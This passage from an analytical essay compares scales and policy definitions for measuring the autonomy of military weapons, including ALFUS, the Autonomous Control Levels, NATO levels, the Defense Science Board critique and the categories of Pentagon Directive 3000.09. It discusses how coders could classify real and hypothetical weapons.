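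A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. System A is an automatic gun that protects a ship on the open sea, and system B is a drone that searches a town for vehicles but waits for approval before it attacks.

| Invented system | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
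| A | 3 | 4 | 9 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

B is more autonomous if the axes count equally, but A is more autonomous if human independence counts for 60 per cent. If the other two axes share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when the weight of human independence passes 3/7, or about 0.43. Whether the right weight is 0.40 or 0.45 depends on what the score is for, and further study of the gun or the drone could not settle it. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot can cope on its own has reason to put a lot of weight on the mission and the environment, while someone who wants to know how far a force could fight without its soldiers has reason to put most of it on human independence.

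Even the number of axes can determine which system ranks higher. Mission and environment overlap, because an enemy makes the mission harder and also fills the surroundings with decoys and gunfire. The group considered merging the two for this reason but kept them separate. If it had averaged them into one axis and given that axis the same weight as human independence, A would have scored 6.25 and B 5.75.

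The scores are ordinal, so agreeing on the weights would not solve the problem. Huang writes that the levels are not linear and that there may be large leaps near the top, where the technology is not ready. Renumbering B's rank for human independence from 5 to 2, without changing the order of the ranks, would put A ahead by 5.3 to 5.0 even with equal weights.

Without weights, one system ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on all three axes and higher on at least one. Neither A nor B meets this test against the other, so they cannot be ranked. A catalogue should print only the three scores, especially if someone may later want to combine scores across a whole force.

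### Attempts to place real machines

Published ALFUS scores for armed systems in service are hard to find. The best-known attempt to place military aircraft on the ALFUS axes, *Platform Autonomy* (Besser and Göge, 2015), has no numbers. It appeared in the journal of NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, which has also proposed its own autonomy levels. The article came out of work by a separate NATO panel on vehicle technology.

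One comparison pairs a medium-altitude drone, a type already in service, with a hypersonic strike vehicle that existed only as a technology demonstration. The drone has a complex mission and a difficult environment, since it flies at about Mach 0.3, within reach of many air defences. Its autonomy is rated "on the lower side". The hypersonic vehicle has a simpler mission, much like a cruise missile's. Its flight conditions are very demanding, but air defences threaten it less, and its autonomy is expected to be on the higher side.

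This ranking makes sense only if "autonomy" means human independence. In the combined measure, the difficulty of the drone's mission would raise its score, but Besser and Göge treat that difficulty as a reason to rank the drone low. Elsewhere in the article, they argue that cruise missiles show automation rather than autonomy, because people choose the target before launch. Yet they give the higher rank to their hypersonic vehicle, which is a kind of cruise missile.

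ALFUS's definition of an unmanned system includes "unattended munitions" but excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, so ALFUS would not normally score those weapons. A loitering munition such as the Harpy could count as either an unmanned aircraft, which the definition includes, or a missile, so two coders could disagree about whether to score it before looking at any metric.

Small drones have had more thorough treatment. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022) describes tests for underground and cramped indoor spaces and turns the results into a score from 0 to 1 on each of three ALFUS-style axes, plus a combined score. On the environment axis, 0 means the drone cannot work efficiently even in simple surroundings, and 1 means it performs well in complex ones. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) uses the same three axes but lets users add or remove features to suit their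 mission, so two laboratories would have to agree on the features before comparing scores. Physical tests can thus replace some of the judgement in ALFUS, but testers need the drone itself, which analysts of a foreign army rarely have.

### What an outsider would need to know

An observer would need the scorer's list of tasks, metrics, weights and method of combining them to reproduce an ALFUS score, and the scorer could publish all of these. The observer would also need facts about the weapon that its owner may keep secret, such as how much of the plan the software produced, how long operators spent on each task and how hard they had to work.

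Huang and colleagues ask whether a system's overall level should be the average over all its missions, and note that this could take "an enormous amount of effort" because every mission might have to be analysed in every required environment. They also leave open how to treat scores that change during a mission. For example, if an operator steers a drone to a town and then lets it search alone, the drone's human independence rises partway through.

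Outside observers can get some of the evidence from photographs and satellite images, which can show terrain, buildings, weather and traffic, and from other sources that may reveal jamming. This evidence shows where a force sent a weapon, but ALFUS is meant to score what the weapon can handle. Observers therefore need to know about failures as well as successful strikes, because a drone that crashes into a wall in a crowded city has been in a complex environment without coping with it.

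Still, ALFUS is the only main scale that scores the difficulty of the surroundings, which matters for weapons already in service. If an army switches the supervised weapon from targeting rockets to targeting trucks on a public road, the weapon stays "on the loop" and its human independence score might not change, but its mission and environment scores should both rise. Investigators can often find out where a weapon struck and what was around it, even when they cannot find out whether anyone approved the attack.

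## Military and NATO scales, and the advice to abandon them

Scoring a machine with ALFUS takes three axes, a list of tasks and a set of weights. Armed forces and their laboratories mostly wanted a simpler scale that gave each machine one number, which they could put in a research plan or a requirement for a new drone. Several such scales appeared between 2002 and 2016. In 2012 the Pentagon's scientific advisers recommended that the department abandon such scales.

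### Autonomous Control Levels

Bruce Clough, an engineer at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, published a scale of Autonomous Control Levels in 2002. The laboratory was developing pilotless aircraft and wanted to measure their autonomy. Clough did not count an autopilot as autonomous, because it carries out a plan exactly as programmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine has cited the laboratory's metrics in an article suggesting that uniformed personnel could evaluate autonomous systems.

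The levels exist in at least two versions. In 2005 the Pentagon published a list that the directors of the armed services' research laboratories had adopted, and many of its steps differ from Clough's:

| Level | Clough's version (2002) | The Pentagon's version (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted | No such level |
| 1 | Carries out a preplanned mission | Remotely guided |
| 2 | Can switch to a changed mission | Diagnoses its own condition |
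| 3 | Responds to faults and events | Adapts to failures and flight conditions |
| 4 | Adapts to faults and events | Replans its route on board |
| 5 | Coordinates with other vehicles | Coordinates within a group |
| 6 | Cooperates with other vehicles | Group replans its tactics |
| 7 | Has knowledge of the battlespace | Group works towards tactical goals |
| 8 | Understands the battlespace | Group distributes control among its members |
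| 9 | Understands the battlespace as part of a swarm | Group works towards strategic goals |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Fully autonomous swarm |

On both lists, a drone moves up the first few levels by coping with its own faults and changing its plans. From level 5 it has to work with other machines, and near the top the group pursues broader goals with less direction. Neither list has a level for human approval of an attack. A drone that a pilot steers by remote control is at level 0 on Clough's list but level 1 on the Pentagon's.

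The emphasis on teamwork makes it hard to rate a weapon that operates alone. Clough's full chart lists what a machine must observe, analyse, decide and do at each level. Choosing targets of opportunity first appears at level 8, as a group task. The Harpy chooses which radar to hit, but it does not need other aircraft to do so. A coder who went by the entry on choosing targets would rate the Harpy 8, while one who also required it to meet every lower level would rate it 4 or below.

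The scale measures flying and planning, so of two American drones of the period, the Global Hawk rates higher than the Predator. The Global Hawk, a reconnaissance aircraft, could fly a whole mission by itself, from take-off to landing, while the Predator relied on a pilot controlling it over a data link. But the Predator was the one that carried missiles in Afghanistan and Iraq. The 2005 version of the scale was also partly a plan. The Pentagon drew it as a chart with a timeline running to 2025 and marked the levels it wanted its next combat drones to reach.

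### The Pentagon's four levels

The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems used a simpler scale, based on how much the operator has to do:

| Level | Name | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human operated | Makes all the decisions | May report what its sensors detect |
| 2 | Human delegated | Switches functions on and off | Performs the functions it has been given, such as engine control |
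| 3 | Human supervised | Gives general permission or direction | Starts actions itself in response to sensor data, within its current task |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Sets goals, and can change them or step in during an emergency | Turns the goals into tasks and performs them without human interaction |

A machine moves up the scale when it needs less human input, and especially when it starts to act on its own initiative at level 3. It does not have to learn or cooperate with other machines to move up.

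The roadmap put American armed drones at level 1 for engagement decisions, because a person decided both whether to use force and which target to hit. It put the automatic modes of the guns that defend ships and bases at level 3, and noted that the United States had operated such guns for decades. Each rating covers only one function or mode. A Predator at level 1 for engagement also had an autopilot, which belongs at level 2. The roadmap also called for a machine's level to change during a mission according to the operator's workload, so it did not treat the level as a fixed property of the machine.

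Some weapons fall between the levels. The Harpy attacks without human interaction after launch, as at level 4, but only within the task its operators set by choosing the area and the signal library, as at level 3. A drone that proposes a target and waits for approval is also hard to place. It acts on its own sensor data, as at level 3, but a person decides on each attack, as at level 1.

The Pentagon's 2011 scale gave guns like the Phalanx a rank of their own, but its next description of its weapons was less informative. Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) quotes a later roadmap, covering 2017 to 2042, in which the Pentagon denies having any weapon that can "search for, identify, track, select, and engage targets" without an operator's input. That can be true of the Phalanx only if switching the gun to automatic, or setting its parameters, counts as operator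 input.

### Two scales written for NATO

The NATO Industrial Advisory Group, through which defence companies advise the alliance, proposed four levels in a 2004 study of drones:

- Level 1: the machine's behaviour depends on the operator's input.
- Level 2: its behaviour depends on fixed, preprogrammed functions.
- Level 3: it pursues goals by following a fixed set of rules, and does not learn.
- Level 4: it can change its own rules to pursue its goals better, within limits that it cannot change.

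Above level 1, the scale ranks machines by the sophistication of their software, and level 4, the highest, requires learning. These rankings do not depend on a person's authority over an attack. An unarmed reconnaissance drone that improved its search pattern as it flew would be at level 4, while a landmine would be at level 2.

The distinction between level 3 and level 4 has become harder to apply as machine learning has spread. Suppose engineers train a drone's automatic target recognition on thousands of images and then freeze the software before delivery. The drone has learned its rules from data, but it can't change them in the field. The wording of level 4 suggests that this drone belongs at level 3, but a coder who counted training before delivery as "learning" would choose level 4. An outside observer couldn't tell whether the drone's software was still changing.

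In 2016 NATO still had no definition of an autonomous weapon. Writing for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Haider and Catarrasi (2016) proposed a set of tiers in *Future Unmanned System Technologies* as a common baseline for the alliance. They found that NATO's official glossary mentioned "autonomous munitions" in its entry for a device that delays arming, but did not explain the term. Their tiers were meant to establish where automation ends and autonomy begins, so the important step between tiers is a change in the kind of machine.

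That boundary is hard to draw for weapons already in service. Haider and Catarrasi report a common understanding within NATO that lethal weapons should not have autonomous capabilities. They describe the Phalanx and Skyshield, another gun that shoots down incoming fire, as "highly automated" and as having almost approached that limit. Once the crew has activated the automatic mode, both guns can fire within seconds of detecting a target. Haider and Catarrasi do not call this autonomous, but the Pentagon's roadmap had called much the same behaviour a "human-supervised autonomous" mode.

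### Why interoperability levels do not measure autonomy

Lists of autonomy scales often include the levels in STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for drones. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre traces it to working groups on bringing unmanned aircraft into NATO's forces, which produced the first version in 2002. The standard is meant to let one country's control station work with another country's drone, whoever built them. Its five levels describe what the station can do:

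- Level 1: receive the drone's data indirectly, for instance through another station.
- Level 2: receive data directly from the drone.
- Level 3: also control the drone's payload, such as a camera.
- Level 4: also control the drone's flight, except for launch and recovery.
- Level 5: also launch and recover the drone.

These levels rank the connection between a station and a drone, and a higher level gives the people at the station more control. A drone that a pilot steers by hand from take-off to landing can be at level 5, and so can a drone that flies the same route by itself, if the station can take over. A loitering munition with no data link has no level, although it may be the most autonomous of the three. In a database, these levels are easy to mistake for autonomy levels because a column headed "level" looks the same for both.

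The levels provide some evidence about human control. If a station can only receive pictures, the people there cannot stop an attack, although people at another station may be able to.

### The case against levels

A Defense Science Board task force reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and concluded in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that they are "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". The task force had seen the armed services, and even separate groups within one service, spend a lot of time and money on competing definitions. It recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels altogether.

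One reason was that a system can be at several levels at the same time, because its designers may leave some functions to a person and delegate others to the computer. A drone might hold its course by itself while one person points the camera and another decides whether to fire.

The division of work also changes during a mission. A drone may take off automatically, be controlled in detail by an operator while over the target area, and then fly itself home. The task force objected that levels encourage people to think a whole class of vehicles can operate at one level for an entire mission.

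The task force's most general complaint was that levels draw attention to the computer. It saw autonomy as a capability of people and machines working together, and so considered levels of computer function the wrong basis for planning. Programmes that aim for higher levels add functions to the machine and neglect the displays and tools that its operators need. The resulting systems are brittle. They work well in expected situations and badly in others, and the armed forces then have to add people to compensate. The Defense Science Board uses American surveillance drones as an example of how staffing can grow. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air. Commanders came to want 85, around the clock and with more demanding sensors, and it was "not uncommon" for one patrol to need 170 people. The report also links more autonomous platforms to new kinds of failure, including deaths from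 friendly fire, and cites research on the Patriot air defence missile.

The task force thought the services had misread Sheridan. It described the original levels as a vocabulary for what people and machines were doing at a given moment in a mission. Military planners had turned them into milestones, as if each level were a separate stage of technical difficulty and a vehicle stayed at one level. The task force saw autonomy as a continuum. It said no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers", because people supervise every system to some degree.

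### Three views in place of one number

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine each system from three sides.

The "cognitive echelon" view classifies the computer's work by whose job it is. At the lowest echelon, an operator controls a vehicle and its sensors. Above that, a team leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles. At the top, a mission commander assesses the whole situation and assigns resources. The task force found that the military had automated the lowest echelon most, while people still did much of the work of matching dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets by hand.

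The timeline view divides a mission into initiation, implementation and termination. For each phase, designers decide which functions to assign to the computer or a person, and how to change the division when something unexpected happens. Most existing automation served the routine part of the middle phase, such as flying between planned points.

The third view covers five trade-offs that adding autonomy can upset:

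| Name | What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected situations, and resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently, and checking that it still makes sense | The system gets stuck with the wrong plan |
| Impact | Centralised and distributed action | Coordination becomes costly |
| Perspectives | Local and global views | People get too much data and decide more slowly |
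| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down |

This works as a checklist for a design review, but two reviewers could not easily compare their results because the trade-offs have no ranks or units. Two of the definitions are also inconsistent. In the table above, which follows the report's own, "impact" concerns centralised and distributed action, and "perspectives" concerns local and global views, but in the list that introduces the trade-offs, these explanations are swapped.

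### Which objections also apply to measurement

The task force was advising people who design and buy machines, and some of its argument against levels does not apply to using them as measures. If planning by levels produces brittle aircraft, that is a good reason to plan differently, but an analyst could still use a level to describe those aircraft.

If a system can be at several levels at once, any single score for it has a serious problem. For example, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on drones that would accompany piloted fighters describes the humans as "on the loop", in contrast to the "in the loop" operators of today's drones. But it also expects a flight leader or mission commander to verify and consent to any use of weapons, which puts that person in the loop for engagement under the Human Rights Watch definitions. Two coders could therefore classify the same aircraft differently,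 as on the loop because of how it flies or in the loop because of how it attacks.

A function profile avoids this problem by listing flight and engagement separately. The task force's own argument depends on something like a profile, because the task force could tell that a system was at several levels only by considering each function separately.

Changes during a mission are harder to capture in a profile. The US National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes autopilots with different modes for different phases of flight. A US Air Force vision for future systems extends sliding autonomy to whole vehicles. In a paper for the US Army, Caton concludes that policy should treat autonomy as varying with context and mission, not as a discrete property of a system.

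A coding rule can deal with part of this. Coders could score target selection at the moment the weapon commits to a target, regardless of who was steering it earlier. For authorised mode, they could record the least human involvement that the rules allow. But they will often have to leave observed use blank, because a strike does not show whether control changed hands just before it.

The levels' focus on the computer matters more for some uses of the score than for others. If the score is meant to show whether a person approved an attack, it can reasonably cover that one decision and leave out the rest of the organisation. The objection is much stronger if someone uses the same score to estimate how many people a force needs. If an upgrade let each American surveillance drone fly itself, the drone's level would rise, but the upgrade would replace only the people who had been flying it, and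 many of the 170 might still be needed. The number of people per patrol is a better measure of staffing needs than any level.

The fact that autonomy is a continuum matters less. Wind speed is also a continuum, and meteorologists divide it into hurricane categories that are useful even though nothing special happens at the boundaries. But meteorologists can settle a borderline case by measuring the wind. Autonomy has no comparable unit of measurement, so coders who disagree about a borderline weapon need clearer definitions or more evidence about which decisions people make and which the weapon makes.

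A person always builds the machine, gives it a task and sends it out. If that means no system is fully autonomous, the top rank of every scale is empty. Coders can avoid this by counting human involvement only from activation onward.

The Defense Science Board also recommended that American intelligence agencies track how adversaries use autonomous systems. Tracking requires measurement, but the three views are not much help with that, and the report does not propose another measure. An intelligence analyst might learn how a foreign drone behaves and how many people operate it, but would rarely know how its designers had balanced efficiency against thoroughness.

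### No common scale since

Neither the Pentagon nor NATO appears to have adopted a common autonomy scale since 2012. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons into categories without numbered levels. The roadmap that Route Fifty describes lays out a rough sequence of development stages, starting with safety features such as collision avoidance, then "robotic wingmen" for piloted aircraft, and eventually people working with nearly autonomous drone swarms. The sequence gives no test for deciding which stage a particular weapon has reached.

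NATO concentrated on definitions. In 2013 and 2014 its transformation command led a project on autonomous systems within a programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union. According to the Multinational Capability Development Campaign's *Policy Guidance Autonomy in Defence Systems*, one of the project's five studies dealt with the meaning of autonomy. In *Autonomous Systems*, a collection they edited for the same command, Williams and Scharre present autonomy as a capability that a system has within an arrangement of organisations, policies and human control. According to the book's preface, truly autonomous systems do not exist. In another chapter, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez argue that a high level of autonomy is not desirable for many tasks, and that the best solutions combine human and machine control. The contributors were giving their own views. Two years after the project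 ended, Haider and Catarrasi were still proposing tiers to fill the gap.

American specialists continued to work without an agreed scale of autonomy. CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, noted that autonomy had no universal definition. In 2020 the National Academies gave the Coast Guard three competing scales as examples without choosing between them. Newman's *Coming to Terms* (2020) listed several rival scales for aircraft and called the phrase "levels of autonomy" unsound, though he thought agreement on a definition was emerging. Penney and Olsen (2022) published another framework, for unmanned aircraft, through the Mitchell Institute, an American centre for the study of air power.

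Drone makers have also proposed scales. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for the American company Exyn, proposed levels for drones that, like ALFUS, take account of how complex the surroundings are. They want the whole industry to agree on these levels, but acknowledge that they are adding "yet another level definition" to those proposed since about 2002. Exyn develops autonomous drones, so it has a commercial interest in how the levels are defined.

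## Policy categories based on the human role in an attack

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, first issued in November 2012, uses three categories instead of numbered levels. Their purpose is to determine which weapons need approval from senior officials before development or fielding. The main test is whether an operator or the weapon selects the target.

### The three categories of Directive 3000.09

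The most recent published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09.

| Category | Who selects the target | Can an operator stop the attack? | Is senior approval necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Not part of the definition | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes, before unacceptable damage occurs | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
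| Other autonomous | The weapon | Not necessarily | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, so a gun that fires by itself is autonomous even if a sailor can stop it. Supervision mainly affects the approval procedure. A supervised weapon is exempt from senior review if it attacks only equipment, such as missiles, and does so to defend a base, a crewed platform or a deployed unmanned vehicle. Three senior officials must approve nearly all other autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need.

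The semi-autonomous category allows more automation than its name suggests. As long as an operator keeps control of the decision to select targets, the weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time its shots and steer itself to the target.

The category also includes some "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch. Their crews use tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. If a crew fires such a missile at a lone warship in an empty sea, the missile can find only the ship the crew chose. If the crew fires it into a busy strait to attack the first warship it recognises, the missile selects the target. A coder therefore cannot tell from the missile's data sheet alone which category applies.

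The Pentagon's directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand. A catalogue that followed it would therefore omit mines, which a catalogue based on the ICRC's approach would include.

Officials must document each decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review, and a working group advises on doubtful cases. If the Pentagon published these decisions, they would be the closest thing to an official categorization of American weapons.

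### One drone under four definitions

Human Rights Watch's loop categories partly match the Pentagon's. Noah Tan writes in Just Security that "in the loop" roughly corresponds to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one.

In its 2021 position, the ICRC makes a single distinction, defining autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The person who activates such a weapon therefore does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

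The British Ministry of Defence formerly used a much stricter definition of "autonomous". Under its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, a system was autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent. A machine that followed fixed rules was classed as automated, however little supervision it had.

Suppose a drone patrols a square ten kilometres on each side for two hours and attacks any vehicle that matches a stored profile of a missile launcher. The drone follows fixed rules. An operator watches its video and has ten seconds to cancel each attack.

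| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Operator-supervised autonomous | The drone selects the launcher, and the operator can stop the attack |
| Human Rights Watch | Human on the loop, or effectively out of it | The operator has a veto, but ten seconds may be too short for real oversight |
| ICRC | Autonomous | The operator knows the profile but not which launcher the drone will strike |
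| Former British definition | Automated | The drone follows rules and does not understand intent |

Under the British definition, removing the operator's cancel button would not change the drone's classification. A country using that definition could own thousands of these drones and truthfully report that it had no autonomous weapons.

The results could also be reversed for a drone that can take an order such as "stop the enemy crossing the river tonight", make its own plan, and then ask permission before every shot. This drone might have qualified as autonomous under the British doctrine, which allowed an autonomous system to have human oversight. The Pentagon would classify it as semi-autonomous, and Human Rights Watch would classify it as having a human in the loop.

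### Detecting a target or deciding to attack it

The American, Human Rights Watch and ICRC definitions all depend on the word "select". The political scientist Heather Roff objected that the word could mean detecting a target or deciding to attack it. If it means detecting, a missile that finds a ship with its own radar has selected the ship, so many ordinary guided missiles count as autonomous. If it means deciding, the British argument about the Phalanx would apply to any weapon with a preset target profile, and almost none would count as autonomous.

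The Pentagon's glossary only partly settles which category applies. It defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", but a semi-autonomous weapon may identify "potential targets". Suppose a drone's automatic target recognition labels an object as a tank. The drone has identified a potential target if an operator still has to decide whether to attack, but it has selected a target if it then attacks without that decision. The software's output is the same in both cases, so a coder needs to know what happens between recognition and attack.

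Another difficulty is that the Pentagon lets semi-autonomous weapons rank the targets an operator has selected. If an operator selects four tanks and sends a drone with one warhead, the drone will destroy whichever tank it ranks first. The Pentagon would still call the drone semi-autonomous because the operator selected the group. A coder who defined target selection as choosing a particular object would say that the drone selected the target.

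In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. But according to Just Security, the drones could also identify and prioritise targets themselves and adjust their flight after losing the radio signal.

### A tank formation that scatters

An operator may select a group of targets, so the permitted size of the group determines how much choice a semi-autonomous weapon can have. The Department of Defense gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels as examples of a "specific target group". A general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. But the definition does not limit the number of targets, the area they occupy or the age of the operator's information.

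Tan tests the definition with a hypothetical attack. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover. Tan asks whether the drones may now search for the individual tanks. That search would arguably break the link to the original human judgement, even if the drones stayed inside their assigned area. If they then attacked unlawfully, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

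The delay could matter because it gives the tanks time to scatter. Suppose they started to move as soon as reconnaissance saw them, and can travel at 30 kilometres an hour. After 20 minutes, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 10 minutes, the area would be only about 79 square kilometres.

Suppose the commander selected 10 tanks, and 30 others of the same model are in the larger area. A drone can recognise the model but not the individual tank. If it attacks one at random, it has a one in four chance of hitting a tank the commander selected. In practice it is attacking a type of tank within an area, and the Pentagon's definition excludes types.

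If a reconnaissance drone had kept all ten tanks in view and passed their positions to the swarm, the tanks would still have been identifiable as the ones the commander selected. The swarm could then have remained semi-autonomous even though the tanks were no longer in formation.

Under the directive, a weapon should complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. A swarm that stopped and requested operator input would fit the semi-autonomous category well. But the limits depend on the commander's intentions, and a commander might have wanted the drones to pursue the tanks for an hour wherever the tanks hid. The rule would then allow the search to continue without settling whether the tanks were still a specific group.

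Coders could also disagree when a weapon hits the wrong target, because the definition of semi-autonomous depends on what the weapon's users intend it to engage. If a drone hit a tank from a different unit than its users intended, one coder could record a failure of a semi-autonomous weapon and another could record an autonomous attack.

Coders could apply a stricter rule and treat a group as specific only while a person or sensor can tell which objects belong to it. They could also record the number of targets, the search area and the time since an operator last confirmed the group.

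### Whether targeting software counts as a weapon

In Tan's example, the drones carry the software that looks for the tanks, but a force could also run such software at a headquarters and have it assign targets to many weapons. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should count this software as an autonomous weapon system. Their definition would cover any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or software that commands one.

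The directive's wording gives them a good argument. A drone that strikes wherever headquarters software sends it does not select its target, so by itself it isn't autonomous. The same is true of the bomb that gets its coordinates from such software. The drone isn't semi-autonomous either, because no operator selected the target. The software cannot count as the operator. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version uses only "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

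The drone and the software together meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. That definition includes a weapon's related equipment, so an official could already classify the combination this way. But someone classifying weapons from a list of drones might never look at the software.

Bondar and Mande also point to the number of drones in modern war. Ukraine uses about 400 types, and its Delta software connects them to sensors and to each other. But people still make the decisions. A typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Bondar and Mande expect that software will soon select and engage targets without an operator, so their proposal is largely about future systems.

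In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn divide military action into deciding to start an operation, choosing targets during it, and using particular weapons against them. Some militaries use AI decision-support systems to recommend targets. People then decide whether to proceed, and pass the targets to operators whose weapons may or may not be autonomous. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that this software is not a weapon system. SIPRI also treated autonomous weapons and decision-support systems as separate categories in 2025.

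Keeping recommendation software separate from weapons has a clear advantage for measurement. The same recommendation could go to an artillery crew, a piloted aircraft or a drone, so labelling the software a weapon would show little about how much the force relies on people to carry out attacks. Bondar and Mande also describe the directive's new scope very broadly, as covering any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which, taken literally, could include software that schedules fuel deliveries.

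The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Software that only recommends targets does not meet Bondar and Mande's own definition, because a person has to intervene before the attack. Horowitz and Kahn likewise assume that a person decides whether to act on each recommendation, so their argument gives much less reason to exclude software that sends targets straight to weapons.

The difficult cases are those in which a person approves targets with little thought. An officer who approves 100 recommendations in an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each. Human Rights Watch's argument about nominal supervision of weapons would apply to these cases too. Horowitz also sees risk in decision-support software. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with him, describes generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater risk than killer drones.

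A catalogue could record the relevant facts without resolving the dispute. For each attack or authorised mode, it could state whether a person, the weapon or other software selected the target, and how long anyone had to review the choice. If one program directs 500 drones, the catalogue should list it once and link it to the drones, because adding it to each drone's entry would make it look like 500 programs.

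### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline for the update fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No revised directive was publicly known by early December, although the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. Any changes to the three categories are therefore unknown.

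The memorandum gives little information about them. It calls for faster adoption of AI, fewer barriers to deployment, and systems that are reliable and controllable, but does not define an autonomous weapon. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon might meet that definition if its operator could stop it but did not have to approve its attacks.

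Tan wants the new text to keep the Pentagon's basic definitions but explain how specific a target group must be and how to classify AI agents that plan operations. Bondar and Mande want it to use the broader definition that includes software.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether a 90-day deadline left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. The Pentagon could add safeguards for all three without calling the recommendation software a weapon.

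Congress may write part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive already requires this for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the requirement can't help a coder tell the two apart. The phrase also has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

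The annual reviews could make comparisons over time harder. If the Pentagon changes a definition, a weapon could move to another category even though its software and use stay the same. Coders should record which edition of the directive they used, and recode older weapons when the definitions change.

### From whether to how autonomous

Horowitz and Kahn want to replace the question "Is it autonomous?" with "How autonomous is it?" Horowitz formerly oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and Kahn was an adviser there. They complain that people use the same terms for a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and for a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. They add that negotiators in Geneva only recently agreed on how to characterise lethal autonomous weapons and have yet to define them.

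Recent accounts of Russia's V2U drone show the problem with a yes-or-no label for autonomy. Tan writes that the drone can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande call it fully autonomous, but say in the same passage that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", which for them also includes planning a route and choosing how to strike.

The Council on Foreign Relations article treats autonomy as a spectrum that depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. A weapon's place on the spectrum reflects how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets. Horowitz and Kahn argue that policymakers need a framework to deal with these differences.

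Weapons that the directive groups together can differ in how much discretion they have. One drone might be allowed to attack only radars within a square kilometre for five minutes, and another to attack any military vehicle in a city for a week. If neither has a supervising operator, the directive classifies both simply as autonomous, but the second has far more discretion.

A scale of discretion would need a way to measure it. Reasonable measures include the number of possible targets, the search area and the time since the last human decision. Investigators could sometimes estimate all three from orders, flight times and images of the area. The second drone is higher on all three, so it would clearly rank above the first.

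Other pairs are harder to rank. A missile that chooses among four ships in 100 square kilometres has fewer possible targets than a drone that chooses among 40 trucks in one square kilometre, but it searches a much larger area. Ranking them requires deciding how much each measure counts. People face the same problem when they combine the three ALFUS axes into one score.

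## Catalogues that coded real weapons function by function

Several researchers have catalogued existing weapons by recording which functions each performs without a person. Their catalogues are closer to function profiles than to single autonomy levels, and they show how much a careful coder can learn from public information.

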